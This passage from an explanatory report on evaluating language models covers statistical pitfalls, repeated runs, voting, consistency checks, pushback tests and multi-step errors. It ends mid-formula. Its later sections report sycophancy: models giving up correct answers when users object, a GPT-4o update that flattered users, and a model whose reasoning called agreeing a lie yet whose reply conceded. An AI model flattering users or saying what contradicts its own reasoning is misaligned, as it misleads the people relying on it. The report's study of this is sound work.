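If GPT-5 mini got every supported hypothesis right, 76% of the hypotheses were supported. If it got some of the supported ones wrong, the share was higher. A program that always printed "true" would therefore score at least 76%, and it would beat GPT-5 mini if the model got fewer than about 96% of the supported hypotheses right.

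In the case most favourable to the model, it answered "true" to 96% of all the hypotheses. Chance agreement is then 0.76 × 0.96 + 0.24 × 0.04, or about 74%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. If 80% of the hypotheses were supported, kappa would be 0.16. Averaging the accuracy on supported and unsupported hypotheses also removes the effect of the base rate. That average is at most 58%, compared with 50% for always answering "true".

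The base rate also weakens two of the paper's other conclusions. Scores on individual hypotheses in 2024 and 2025 were strongly correlated (r = 0.771), which Cicek and colleagues take as a sign that the model's reasoning had hardly changed. But two models that answer "true" to nearly everything will fail on the same unsupported hypotheses, however they reason. ChatGPT did best on mediation hypotheses, in which one thing affects another through a third (9.29 right answers out of ten), and worst on moderation hypotheses, in which the effect depends on circumstances (7.35). The researchers attribute this to difficulty with conditional reasoning. The gap could equally have arisen because the journals' mediation hypotheses were supported more often. To rule that out, the paper would need to report the share of each type that was supported.

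Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a supported hypothesis may be false and an unsupported one true. If a study missed a real effect because it had too few participants, "true" would be the better answer but would count as an error. The 16.4% is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of knowledge, but it is still good evidence that the model tended to agree with whatever statement it was given. That tendency is the finding most worth retesting now that ChatGPT uses newer models. A better test would include equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses.

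### More questions or more repeats

A tester who can afford 1,000 answers could ask 1,000 questions once or 100 questions ten times. For estimating accuracy, the first is nearly always better. The score's variance, the square of its standard error, shows why. For N questions asked k times each, it is:

Var(score) = (V_q + V_r / k) / N

V_q measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. It is the variance, across questions, of the model's chance p of answering correctly. V_r measures how much the answers vary from run to run, and is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions. Repeating each question reduces only V_r's contribution to the variance of the average score, while adding questions reduces the contributions of both.

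V_q and V_r add up to a(1 − a), where a is the model's average accuracy. If the model gets the same questions right every time, V_r is zero and repeats add no information. If it has the same chance of answering every question correctly, V_q is zero and a repeat provides as much information as a new question. In practice, V_q is usually larger.

In the 2025 hypothesis test, V_q and V_r add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Since only 13.2% of the hypotheses got both right and wrong answers, V_r is at most about 0.035. The table uses that maximum, which makes repeats look as useful as possible.

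| Design | Number of answers | 95% interval around 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 719 hypotheses, once | 719 | ± 2.9 points |
| 719 hypotheses, ten times | 7,190 | ± 2.6 points |
| 7,190 hypotheses, once | 7,190 | ± 0.9 points |

The true intervals are somewhat wider because several hypotheses often came from the same article. Even so, collecting ten times as many answers to the same hypotheses hardly narrowed the interval, whereas using ten times more hypotheses would have reduced its width by about two-thirds.

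Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found much the same with newer models. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, 79.7% of the problems were solved in all five runs or in none. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most. The runs used a temperature of 0.3, and repeats would probably matter more at a higher temperature or on a test with more problems of medium difficulty.

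A common mistake is to treat repeats as new questions. With 99 problems and five runs, calculating the interval from 495 answers makes it about half as wide as it should be. With correct intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

New questions cost more than new answers, because someone has to write and check them. If a question costs c_q and an answer costs c_a, the best number of repeats for a fixed budget is:

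k = √(V_r × c_q / (V_q × c_a))

Zhou and colleagues found that the variance between repeated answers to the same question was about 0.28 times the variance between questions. With that ratio, the formula gives about five repeats per question if a question costs as much as 100 answers, and one or two if it costs as much as ten. The exact number doesn't matter much, because precision changes slowly around the best value. They recommend doing a pilot with two or three runs to estimate both variances roughly, then spending the rest of the budget on questions.

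Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. If V_d is the variance, across questions, of the gap between the two models' chances of being right, the variance of the difference between their scores is:

Var(difference) = (V_d + (V_r of model A + V_r of model B) / k) / N

When the same questions are hard for both models, V_d is small and most of the remaining variation comes from individual runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports this pattern across many tests and pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable if the tester runs each problem once and compares only their overall scores. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging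 many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Both models in the ChatGPT hypothesis test judged the same hypotheses, which made the comparison more precise. The gain from 76.5% to 80% had a standard error of just under one point and was statistically significant. With a different set of hypotheses each year, the standard error would have been about two points, and the same gain could easily have been chance.

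If a company only wants to know how its chatbot handles a fixed list of 50 customer questions, V_q drops out and the variance is V_r / (N × k). Because the list is fixed, the company can make the score more precise only by repeating the questions. Measuring a same-answer rate or an all-correct rate also requires repeats.

### Taking a majority vote

Testers can also use repeats to choose an answer. In majority voting, also known as self-consistency, they ask a question many times and keep the most frequent answer. This raises the chance of a correct answer if the model's most likely answer is right, and lowers it if that answer is wrong. The table shows the chance that a vote on a yes/no question gives the right answer, assuming independent runs.

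| Chance that one answer is right | 1 run | 5 runs | 11 runs | 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 75% | 85% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 25% | 15% |

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split. An answer that comes up 40% of the time will usually beat three others that each come up 20% of the time.

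How much voting helps therefore depends on how many questions are in the first row and how many in the second. In the 2025 hypothesis test, ChatGPT was right at most three times out of ten on 17.9% of the hypotheses, so a majority vote would have got all of these wrong. Voting could not have raised accuracy above 82.1%, about two points above the average for a single answer, and it would have required ten answers per hypothesis instead of one.

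Voting can lower accuracy on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on a set of difficult science problems and found that, on most of them, a vote among 64 answers had lower expected accuracy than a single answer. The researchers looked for a way to tell in advance, with little computation, which problems to vote on, but neither agreement among a few answers nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens worked.

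Another idea is to give more weight to answers in which the model's probabilities show more confidence. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested 280 combinations of weighting method, test and model. None beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

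A tester can also overrule the majority answer with extra reasoning or a second model. This can correct a wrong answer or replace a right one with a wrong one, and the overall score shows only the net effect. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts corrections and new errors separately for three reasoning models on competition mathematics. A second model could improve a weaker model's results, but the study did not establish that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

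### Agreement as evidence that an answer is right

Users who can't check an answer may want to ask several times and trust it if it stays the same. How much this tells them depends on how often wrong answers coincide. Suppose a model is right with probability a, independently on each run, and two wrong answers match with probability c. When two answers agree, the chance that they are right is:

a² / (a² + (1 − a)² × c)

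When a model that is right 60% of the time gives the same answer twice, that answer has a 96% chance of being right if wrong answers match one time in ten, and a 79% chance if they match six times in ten. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers always match, so the chance falls to 69%. These figures are optimistic because real errors cluster on particular questions.

Even when ChatGPT gives the same answer every time, that can be weak evidence that the answer is right. In the 2025 hypothesis test, the model gave ten identical answers to 86.8% of the hypotheses, and 84% of those answers were right, barely better than the 80% for all answers. Disagreement was the more useful signal, since answers to the remaining hypotheses were right only about half the time.

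Agreement among repeated answers is also much better evidence of correctness for some models than for others. In Atil and colleagues' college mathematics test, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on 50 of the 100 questions and was right on 44 of those, or 88%. GPT-3.5 did so on 89 questions but was right on only 34 of them, or 38%. Trusting an answer because all ten runs agreed would have worked fairly well with GPT-4o and very badly with GPT-3.5.

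*Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tested whether agreement among a model's answers indicates that they are right. Each of 16 models answered every question 30 times. The table gives two measures, averaged over the models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Calibration error is the average gap between the level of agreement and the share of answers that were right.

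| Test | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.861 | 0.142 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.858 | 0.225 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.131 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual answers) | 0.792 | 0.393 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.224 |
| MMLU (high school statistics) | 0.577 | 0.382 |

AUROC was lowest on the two multiple-choice tests, perhaps because wrong answers match more often when there are few options. On SimpleQA, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the rate of agreement differed from the rate of correct answers by 39 percentage points on average. Agreement could therefore help a user decide which of 100 answers to check first, but not estimate how many are wrong. Asking the models how confident they were did worse than agreement on all six tests, with an AUROC between 0.49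 and 0.54.

Agreement may become a weaker signal as models do more reasoning. Althoubi ran the same models with and without reasoning, collecting 74,944 answers on five tests. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two independent wrong answers more likely to match. On tests with no fixed list of options, models using reasoning also gave only 43% to 65% as many different answers as they did without it. A reasoning model may be right more often, but when it is wrong, asking again is less likely to reveal the mistake. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) describes such repeated errors as the case where agreement fails as a measure of uncertainty.

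Agreement is also much weaker evidence if the answers aren't independent. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines a method that saves time by checking a model's answer at several points in a single chain of thought and stopping once the answer no longer changes. These answers build on the same earlier steps, so a mistake in those steps affects all of them. For the same reason, a new chat is better for getting a second opinion.

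To measure how reliably agreement indicates a correct answer for a particular model and type of question, a tester can ask a few hundred questions with known answers ten times each, group the questions by how many of the ten answers agree, and calculate the accuracy in each group. If 95% of the unanimous answers are right, such answers may be reliable enough for low-stakes use. The result applies only to similar questions and prompts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30 and added misleading material to the prompts, such as other supposed participants agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

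## Rewording the question and disputing the answer

Users rarely repeat a question in the same words, and they may misspell a name or object to the reply. Testers therefore also vary the wording of their questions, and in some tests they dispute the model's answers.

### Four logical checks

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, checked whether ChatGPT's answers to related questions were logically compatible. In their four rules, f is the model's answer, ¬X is the opposite of X, and the arrow means "implies". The last column gives failures they recorded for ChatGPT.

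| Check | Rule | A failure by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | f(X) = f(Y) if X and Y mean the same | From a sentence about kids playing in water, it concluded that children were "fleeing from zombies" but not that kids were "running from zombies" |
| Negation | f(X) ≠ f(¬X) | It judged that "Mr Bush arrives" and "Mr Bush doesn't arrive" both matched a report of his arrival |
| Swapped order | f(X, Y) = f(Y, X) | It judged that two sentences about a pizza order meant the same, but not when they changed places |
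| Transitivity | If X → Y and Y → Z, then X → Z | It gave "carry" the same meaning for sound and airwaves, and for airwaves and camping gear, but not for sound and camping gear |

Jang and Lukasiewicz applied these checks to four existing tests. MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same, RTE and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, and WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They sampled 200 items from any test that had more than 1,000. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that changed, with ChatGPT's figure before the slash and GPT-4's after it.

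| Test | Paraphrase from the dataset | Paraphrase by the model itself | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 9.4 / 16.3 | 14.4 / 13.4 | 13.0 / 11.0 |
| RTE | 11.3 / 12.5 | 13.7 / 12.5 | 45.0 / 54.5 |
| SNLI | 20.0 / 19.0 | 20.5 / 22.0 | 5.0 / 2.0 |
| WiC | 14.3 / 12.9 | 18.4 / 13.8 | 20.0 / 6.5 |

ChatGPT changed its verdict on 9% to 20% of the dataset's paraphrases and on 14% to 21% of the paraphrases it wrote itself, though some of its own may have altered the meaning. Two older models trained for these tasks changed their verdicts on 4.5% to 9.3% of the dataset's paraphrases.

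The 45.0% for swapped sentences on RTE, the worst of the figures, overstates the fault because entailment works in one direction. "Kim owns a dog" follows from "Kim owns a poodle", but not the other way round, so a model can change its verdict when the sentences are swapped and still be consistent. The dataset is meant to avoid this problem by including only pairs in which, according to the reference answer, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. But when ChatGPT wrongly judged that it did follow, a different verdict after the swap didn't contradict the first one. When Jang and Lukasiewicz recalculated the rate using only the pairs that ChatGPT had judged correctly, it fell to 19.7%.

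Much of the 45.0% therefore came from wrong answers rather than inconsistency. ChatGPT must have misjudged at least 63 pairs in their original order for both rates to hold in a sample of 200. Even 19.7% may be too high, because the check can count correct answers as failures. If the first sentence is about a dog and the second about a poodle, the second doesn't follow from the first, but the dog sentence does follow from the poodle sentence when they are swapped. A model that changes its verdict is right both times, yet it fails the check unless the makers of the dataset removed such pairs.

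On MRPC, the order of the two sentences shouldn't matter, but ChatGPT changed 13.0% of its verdicts when they were swapped. In the pizza failure, which comes from this test, ChatGPT first explained that one sentence was a simplified version of the other. After the swap, it objected that only one of them mentioned pepperoni.

The negation check needs a similar correction. If a model has already classified two sentences as different in meaning, adding "not" to one of them is no reason to change the classification. On MRPC, the correction reduced ChatGPT's failure rate from 26.0% to 7.0%.

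GPT-4 showed no discernible improvement over ChatGPT in 77% of the test cases. Its clearest gains were on WiC, where it failed on transitivity 3.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for ChatGPT. But many of the tests had only about 200 items, so they could easily have missed a real improvement of five points. Adding two worked examples to the prompt generally made ChatGPT less consistent. On paraphrased WiC items, the rate at which it changed its answer doubled to 30.3%.

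Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked models which options in a multiple-choice question were correct and, separately, which were incorrect. Anyone with a multiple-choice test can repeat this negation check. When asked for the largest whole number n for which 101 × n² is at most 10,000, GPT-4 correctly picked 9, but it also listed 9 among the incorrect options.

Their score is 100% minus the F1 score between the options a model calls correct and those it leaves off its list of incorrect options. GPT-4 averaged 40%, the lowest and therefore best result of six models. An incomplete list of incorrect options also raises the score, so GPT-4 didn't necessarily contradict itself on 40% of the questions. Two changes to the prompt helped: giving the reasoning behind each option, and explaining that incorrect options are the ones that aren't correct.

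### Misspelt and paraphrased questions

Tan and colleagues tested whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. They asked 1,433 questions in their original form, with spelling errors and in paraphrase. They called a model stable on a question if it got all three versions right or all three wrong. ChatGPT was stable on 79.06% of the questions and GPT-4 on 91.70%.

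| Model | Right on all three | Wrong on all three | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 30% | 46% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 36% | 8% |

ChatGPT's answers were wrong in nearly half of the cases counted as stable. GPT-3 was almost as stable, mainly because it was wrong so often. A model that names three different wrong people also counts as stable, so the stability rate doesn't measure how often a model repeats the same answer.

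Average accuracy hides most of these changes. If the published counts list the versions in the order given above, ChatGPT got 54% of the original questions right, 50% of the misspelt ones and 52% of the paraphrased ones. These averages differ by at most four percentage points, but ChatGPT got one question in five right in some versions and wrong in others.

GPT-4's figure may overstate its stability. On the same assumption about order, ChatGPT was right on one altered version of a question and wrong on the other 180 times, while GPT-4 never was. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since GPT-4's results changed between the original and the altered versions on 119 questions. The team may have counted the same replies twice. GPT-4 would then have faced only two versions of each question, which makes it easier to stay consistent. With the original and only one altered version, ChatGPT would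 have scored 85% or 86%, so the real gap between the models may be about half as large as it looks.

Tan and colleagues also didn't repeat the original wording, so they couldn't separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs. Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) made that comparison in *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?* They collected 122 popular misconceptions, such as the belief that websites using HTTPS are trustworthy. In March 2023 they told ChatGPT that they had heard each claim and asked whether it was true.

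| | One reply | Five replies to the same wording | Five replies to five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported the claim at least once | 16.4% | 27.0% | 33.6% |
| Rejected the claim every time | 70.5% | 58.2% | 45.9% |
| Took the same position every time | Not applicable | 70.5% | 54.9% |

The rise from 16.4% to 27.0% is due to the number of replies, not the wording. The researchers counted an error if any reply supported the claim, so five replies gave five chances of an error. Comparing the last two columns shows the effect of rewording. The error rate rose by 6.6 points, or eight claims, which could be chance. But ChatGPT also kept to one position on 19 fewer claims, which is stronger evidence that the wording mattered.

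All the claims in the set were supposed to be false, so a program that always replied "no" would have scored perfectly. The study therefore measures whether ChatGPT rejects false claims, not whether it can tell them from true ones. About 3% of ChatGPT's replies to the repeated questions began by agreeing with the claim and then explained why it was wrong. The researchers counted these as correct, but such replies could easily mislead a hurried reader.

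### Checks that need no reference answer

Consistency checks also work when nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast events, using 380 questions in a total of 1,220 versions. A model that gives a 30% chance that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 should give a 70% chance that they won't. If it gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the tester can't tell which.

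The size of a negation failure is:

|P(A) − (1 − P(not A))|

In the Senate example this is |0.3 − 0.6|, or 0.3. Fluri and colleagues called anything above 0.2 a strong violation. They also paraphrased questions and asked about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record. Finally, they tested whether forecasts for pairs of events obeyed Bayes' rule, in which P(A | B) is the chance of A if B happens:

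P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better except on Bayes' rule, where the standard was far stricter. The researchers took the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of four percentage points was enough to reach the threshold of 0.2, compared with 20 points for negation.

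The team also asked the same questions four times without rewording them. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong paraphrasing violations, so most came from the wording. The researchers then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together. Its strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but its paraphrasing violations rose slightly, so improving a model's results on one check may not improve them on another.

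The same approach can test decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it when the researchers made the suspects' criminal records worse.

Failing a check proves that something is wrong, but passing is only weak evidence that the answers are accurate. A program that gave every event a 50% chance would pass the negation, paraphrasing and Bayes checks without using any information about the world.

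### How newer models handle rewording

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reworded factual questions that each model had answered correctly, and found that GPT-5 was much less sensitive to rewording than the other models. With one paraphrase per question, GPT-5 got between 4.5% and 9.9% wrong, depending on the test and the version of the paraphrasing program. DeepSeek-V3 got between 23% and 46% wrong. With five paraphrases per question, GPT-5 got at least one wrong for 12% to 26% of the questions.

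Ordinary rewording would probably cause fewer errors, since Yu and colleagues trained their program to find paraphrases that made a small Qwen model fail. Some of the errors may also have nothing to do with wording. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time and the tester keeps the question because the first answer was right, the model will still get it wrong 10% of the time when asked again in the same words.

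More reassuringly, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that rewording 262 prompts caused no statistically reliable shift in four models' decisions. However, the comparison used overall rates, and ChatGPT's 2023 results show that these can stay steady while many individual answers change.

A tester can get a figure for a current model by copying the design Chen and colleagues used, which collects five replies to one wording and one reply to each of five wordings. A person should check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning, and the test set should include true claims as well as false ones.

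### When the user disputes a right answer

In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) tested whether ChatGPT keeps a correct answer when a user wrongly objects. They took questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and had a second copy of ChatGPT play a user with a wrong solution. The two copies gave their solutions, then argued for two rounds. ChatGPT failed if the two agreed on a wrong answer.

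In one conversation, ChatGPT correctly worked out that a woman had 48 brownies left after a party. The simulated user objected that 66 brownies were "equivalent to 660 individual brownies". ChatGPT apologised and agreed that 480 were left.

The researchers tested each question in two conversations, one starting with the model's solution and one with the user's. In their main figures, they counted a question as a failure if either conversation went wrong, so the average failure rate for a single conversation is lower.

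| Test | ChatGPT, either conversation | ChatGPT, average | GPT-4, either conversation | GPT-4, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.6% | 24.1% | 32.0% | 18.0% |
| PrOntoQA (formal logic) | 79.2% | 50.5% | 19.0% | 10.2% |
| StrategyQA (everyday knowledge) | 22.8% | 11.9% | 8.7% | 5.0% |

The results also depend on how vague answers are scored. The researchers counted "it depends" as a success on everyday questions, because many of these had no definite answer. Counting it as a failure would have raised ChatGPT's failure rate on StrategyQA from 22.8% to 50.2%.

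Confidence made little difference to whether ChatGPT defended a correct answer. To gauge confidence, the team asked it each question nine more times. Even among the mathematics questions it got right all nine times, it gave up the correct answer in 35.1% of cases, compared with 41.6% overall. In half of the 30 failed mathematics conversations that the researchers read, ChatGPT had simply conceded.

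### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

A model that never changed its answer would pass Wang and colleagues' test perfectly, but it would reject a user's valid corrections. A good test therefore also challenges wrong answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a regressive rate, the share of right answers that become wrong after an objection, and a progressive rate, the share of wrong answers that become right.

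Let a be the model's accuracy before the objection, r the regressive rate and g the progressive rate. Its accuracy afterwards is:

a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × g

Objecting to every answer therefore raises accuracy only if:

g / r > a / (1 − a)

If a model initially answers 80% of questions correctly, objecting to its answers raises its accuracy only if wrong answers are corrected at more than four times the rate at which right answers become wrong. At 50%, the rate of correction only has to be higher than the rate of new errors. Objections can therefore raise a model's accuracy on hard questions and lower the same model's accuracy on easy ones.

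Researchers disagree about how often models correct themselves. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that objections with no new information led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), models with room to finish their reasoning corrected wrong answers more than they abandoned right ones. Without that room, the rates of correcting and abandoning answers rose and fell together, as if the model had a general tendency to change its answer. Differences in reply length might explain part of the disagreement, so a test that forces one-word replies could make a model look more sycophantic than it is in ordinary chats.

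The wording of the objection also matters. According to *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), some earlier tests used a single sentence of doubt, while others suggested a particular answer or cited an authority. A model that repeats any answer the user suggests will have a perfect progressive rate when the suggestions are correct and a very high regressive rate when they are wrong, which is another reason to report both.

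### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model was too agreeable, flattering them and endorsing bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because the results of its standard tests and user trial looked good. None of its checks before launch specifically measured sycophancy. A user trial is unlikely to catch this fault, because people often like being agreed with.

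### Pushback on models from 2026

When an answer is easy to check, the best current models can stand by it even if a user disputes it. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that support bridges and roofs. Each model received a student's correct solution and a message in which the student insisted that the solution was wrong. The student said that friends, the professor and the textbook all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was.

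On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the student's correct work in 1.6% to 50.0% of cases, depending on the model. The leading models almost always confirmed it. Every model also found at least 90% of the errors that the researchers had put into other solutions, so the leading models weren't just approving everything. It is less clear how much of the variation comes from social pressure, because the researchers never asked a neutral question about the correct solutions, and a real textbook answer that differed from the student's would be a good reason for doubt.

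Models are much more likely to give in when the user keeps arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who keeps finding new arguments for up to 25 turns. It used 100 questions that assume something false and 100 that assume a stereotype. When one simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they sense metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. The table shows the share of conversations in which each model had accepted the user's claim.

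| Model | False facts, 5 turns | False facts, 10 turns | False facts, 25 turns | Stereotypes, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model never gave the correct position. Few users would argue for 25 turns, but the results are already poor after five, the first of which is only the question.

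The rates may be too high because a single error by the judge can fail a model. Claude Sonnet 5 judges every reply, and the conversation stops at the first one it classifies as giving in. If it wrongly classified 1% of replies this way, 22% of models that never gave in would fail by the 25th turn. On the false facts, a person agreed with 86% of the judge's verdicts in a sample of 50 replies. In one row of the table, Claude Sonnet 5 judged its own replies.

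Models that gave in had usually kept track of the right answer. Tang and colleagues analysed replies in which a model gave in and its reasoning was readable, and the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of them. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning included a statement that agreeing would be a lie and a plan for a correction, but the correction never appeared in the reply. Appeals to emotion were the tactic most associated with a weaker position.

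The clearest improvement since 2023 is in how models respond to a single objection to an answer they can verify. GPT-4 gave up its correct answer in 18% of Wang and colleagues' mathematics conversations, while the leading models in the truss test almost never rejected correct work. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Even the most resistant of the four models in *SPINE* often gave in under repeated pressure on factual questions.

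### Questions revealed over several messages

Accuracy can also fall in a conversation where the user never disputes an answer. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, a boy wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting only in the last message, a model may already have answered three hours and will have to revise that.

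The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summaries, and ran each instruction ten times in each setting. On average, performance was 39% lower when the information arrived one piece at a time. As a control, the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, and the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the new wording explains little of the loss. GPT-4o, for example, scored 93.8% on the original mathematics problems, 91.9% on the lists and 67.9% when the pieces came one at a time.

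Most of the loss came from greater variation between runs. For each instruction, the researchers compared a model's good runs (90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (10th percentile). The good runs scored 16% lower than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models often answered before they had all the information, then relied too much on their earlier answers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others.

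Lowering the temperature to zero helped much less when instructions came in pieces. It cut GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 to 2.8 points with complete instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 with instructions in pieces. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Repeating information helped more, as the average scores on four of the tasks show.

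| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per message, with a full summary at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Even the summary didn't restore the original scores, perhaps because the earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation. So a user whose chat has gone wrong will probably do better to put everything into one message in a new chat.

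The simulated conversations were easier than real ones in some respects. They always supplied all the necessary information, and they ended as soon as the model gave a right answer, so it had no chance to switch to a wrong one. However, real users don't always split their requests into so many pieces. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with fewer pieces and found that splitting a request across two messages was enough to cause the problem.

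ChatGPT has replaced all the OpenAI models in this study, so the size of the loss needs measuring again. A tester can do that with existing questions by comparing three versions of each: the original, the question split into pieces but sent in one message, and the same pieces sent one per message.

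## Testing complex questions and multi-step reasoning

A request is harder for a model when it is split over several messages, but some questions are hard even when asked in a single message, because answering them requires several facts or steps.

### What makes a question complex

Tan and colleagues used a program to grade answers to about 190,000 questions. They labelled each question with the operations needed to answer it. This table illustrates the labels with new examples.

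| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Multi-hop | Where was the director of *Jaws* born? |
| Counting | How many films has Steven Spielberg directed? |
| Comparison | Is the Danube longer than the Rhine? |
| Filtering | Which of Spielberg's films came out before 1980? |
| Set operation | Which countries border both France and Germany? |
| Star-shaped | Which 1975 film did Spielberg direct with Richard Dreyfuss in the cast? |

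A multi-hop question requires following a chain of facts, such as from *Jaws* to its director, Steven Spielberg, and then to his birthplace, Cincinnati. In a star-shaped question, several facts point to the same answer. Many questions combine operations.

A model that answers "Los Angeles" to the *Jaws* question may not know who directed the film or where Spielberg was born. It may also know both facts and fail to join them. A tester can find out by asking for each fact separately, in new conversations. With invented numbers, the results for 100 two-hop questions might look like this:

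| | Full question right | Full question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows both facts | 56 | 14 |
| Model lacks at least one fact | 3 | 27 |

The model's accuracy is 59%, but only 14 of its 41 errors are failures of reasoning. When it has the facts, it combines them correctly 80% of the time. The three correct answers it gave without having all the facts are lucky guesses or shortcuts. Since answers vary between runs, the tester should ask for each fact several times.

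A quicker method is to put the facts in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, about two-thirds of its errors disappeared, so those errors probably came from missing knowledge.

### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the answer, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to s:

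H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all right | 100 steps all right | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Less than 0.01% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it would let the model handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

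The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task. To check this, the researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the knowledge needed, so the model only had to carry out the steps. Without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this part of the study, was getting fewer than half of the totals right within 15 turns.

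Accuracy also fell as the task went on. The researchers edited the conversation to vary the number of mistakes in the model's earlier answers, and found that more mistakes made its later answers less accurate. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not.

The formula also assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, allow for recovery. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, and c the chance of getting back on track after one. The chance s of being right after n steps is then:

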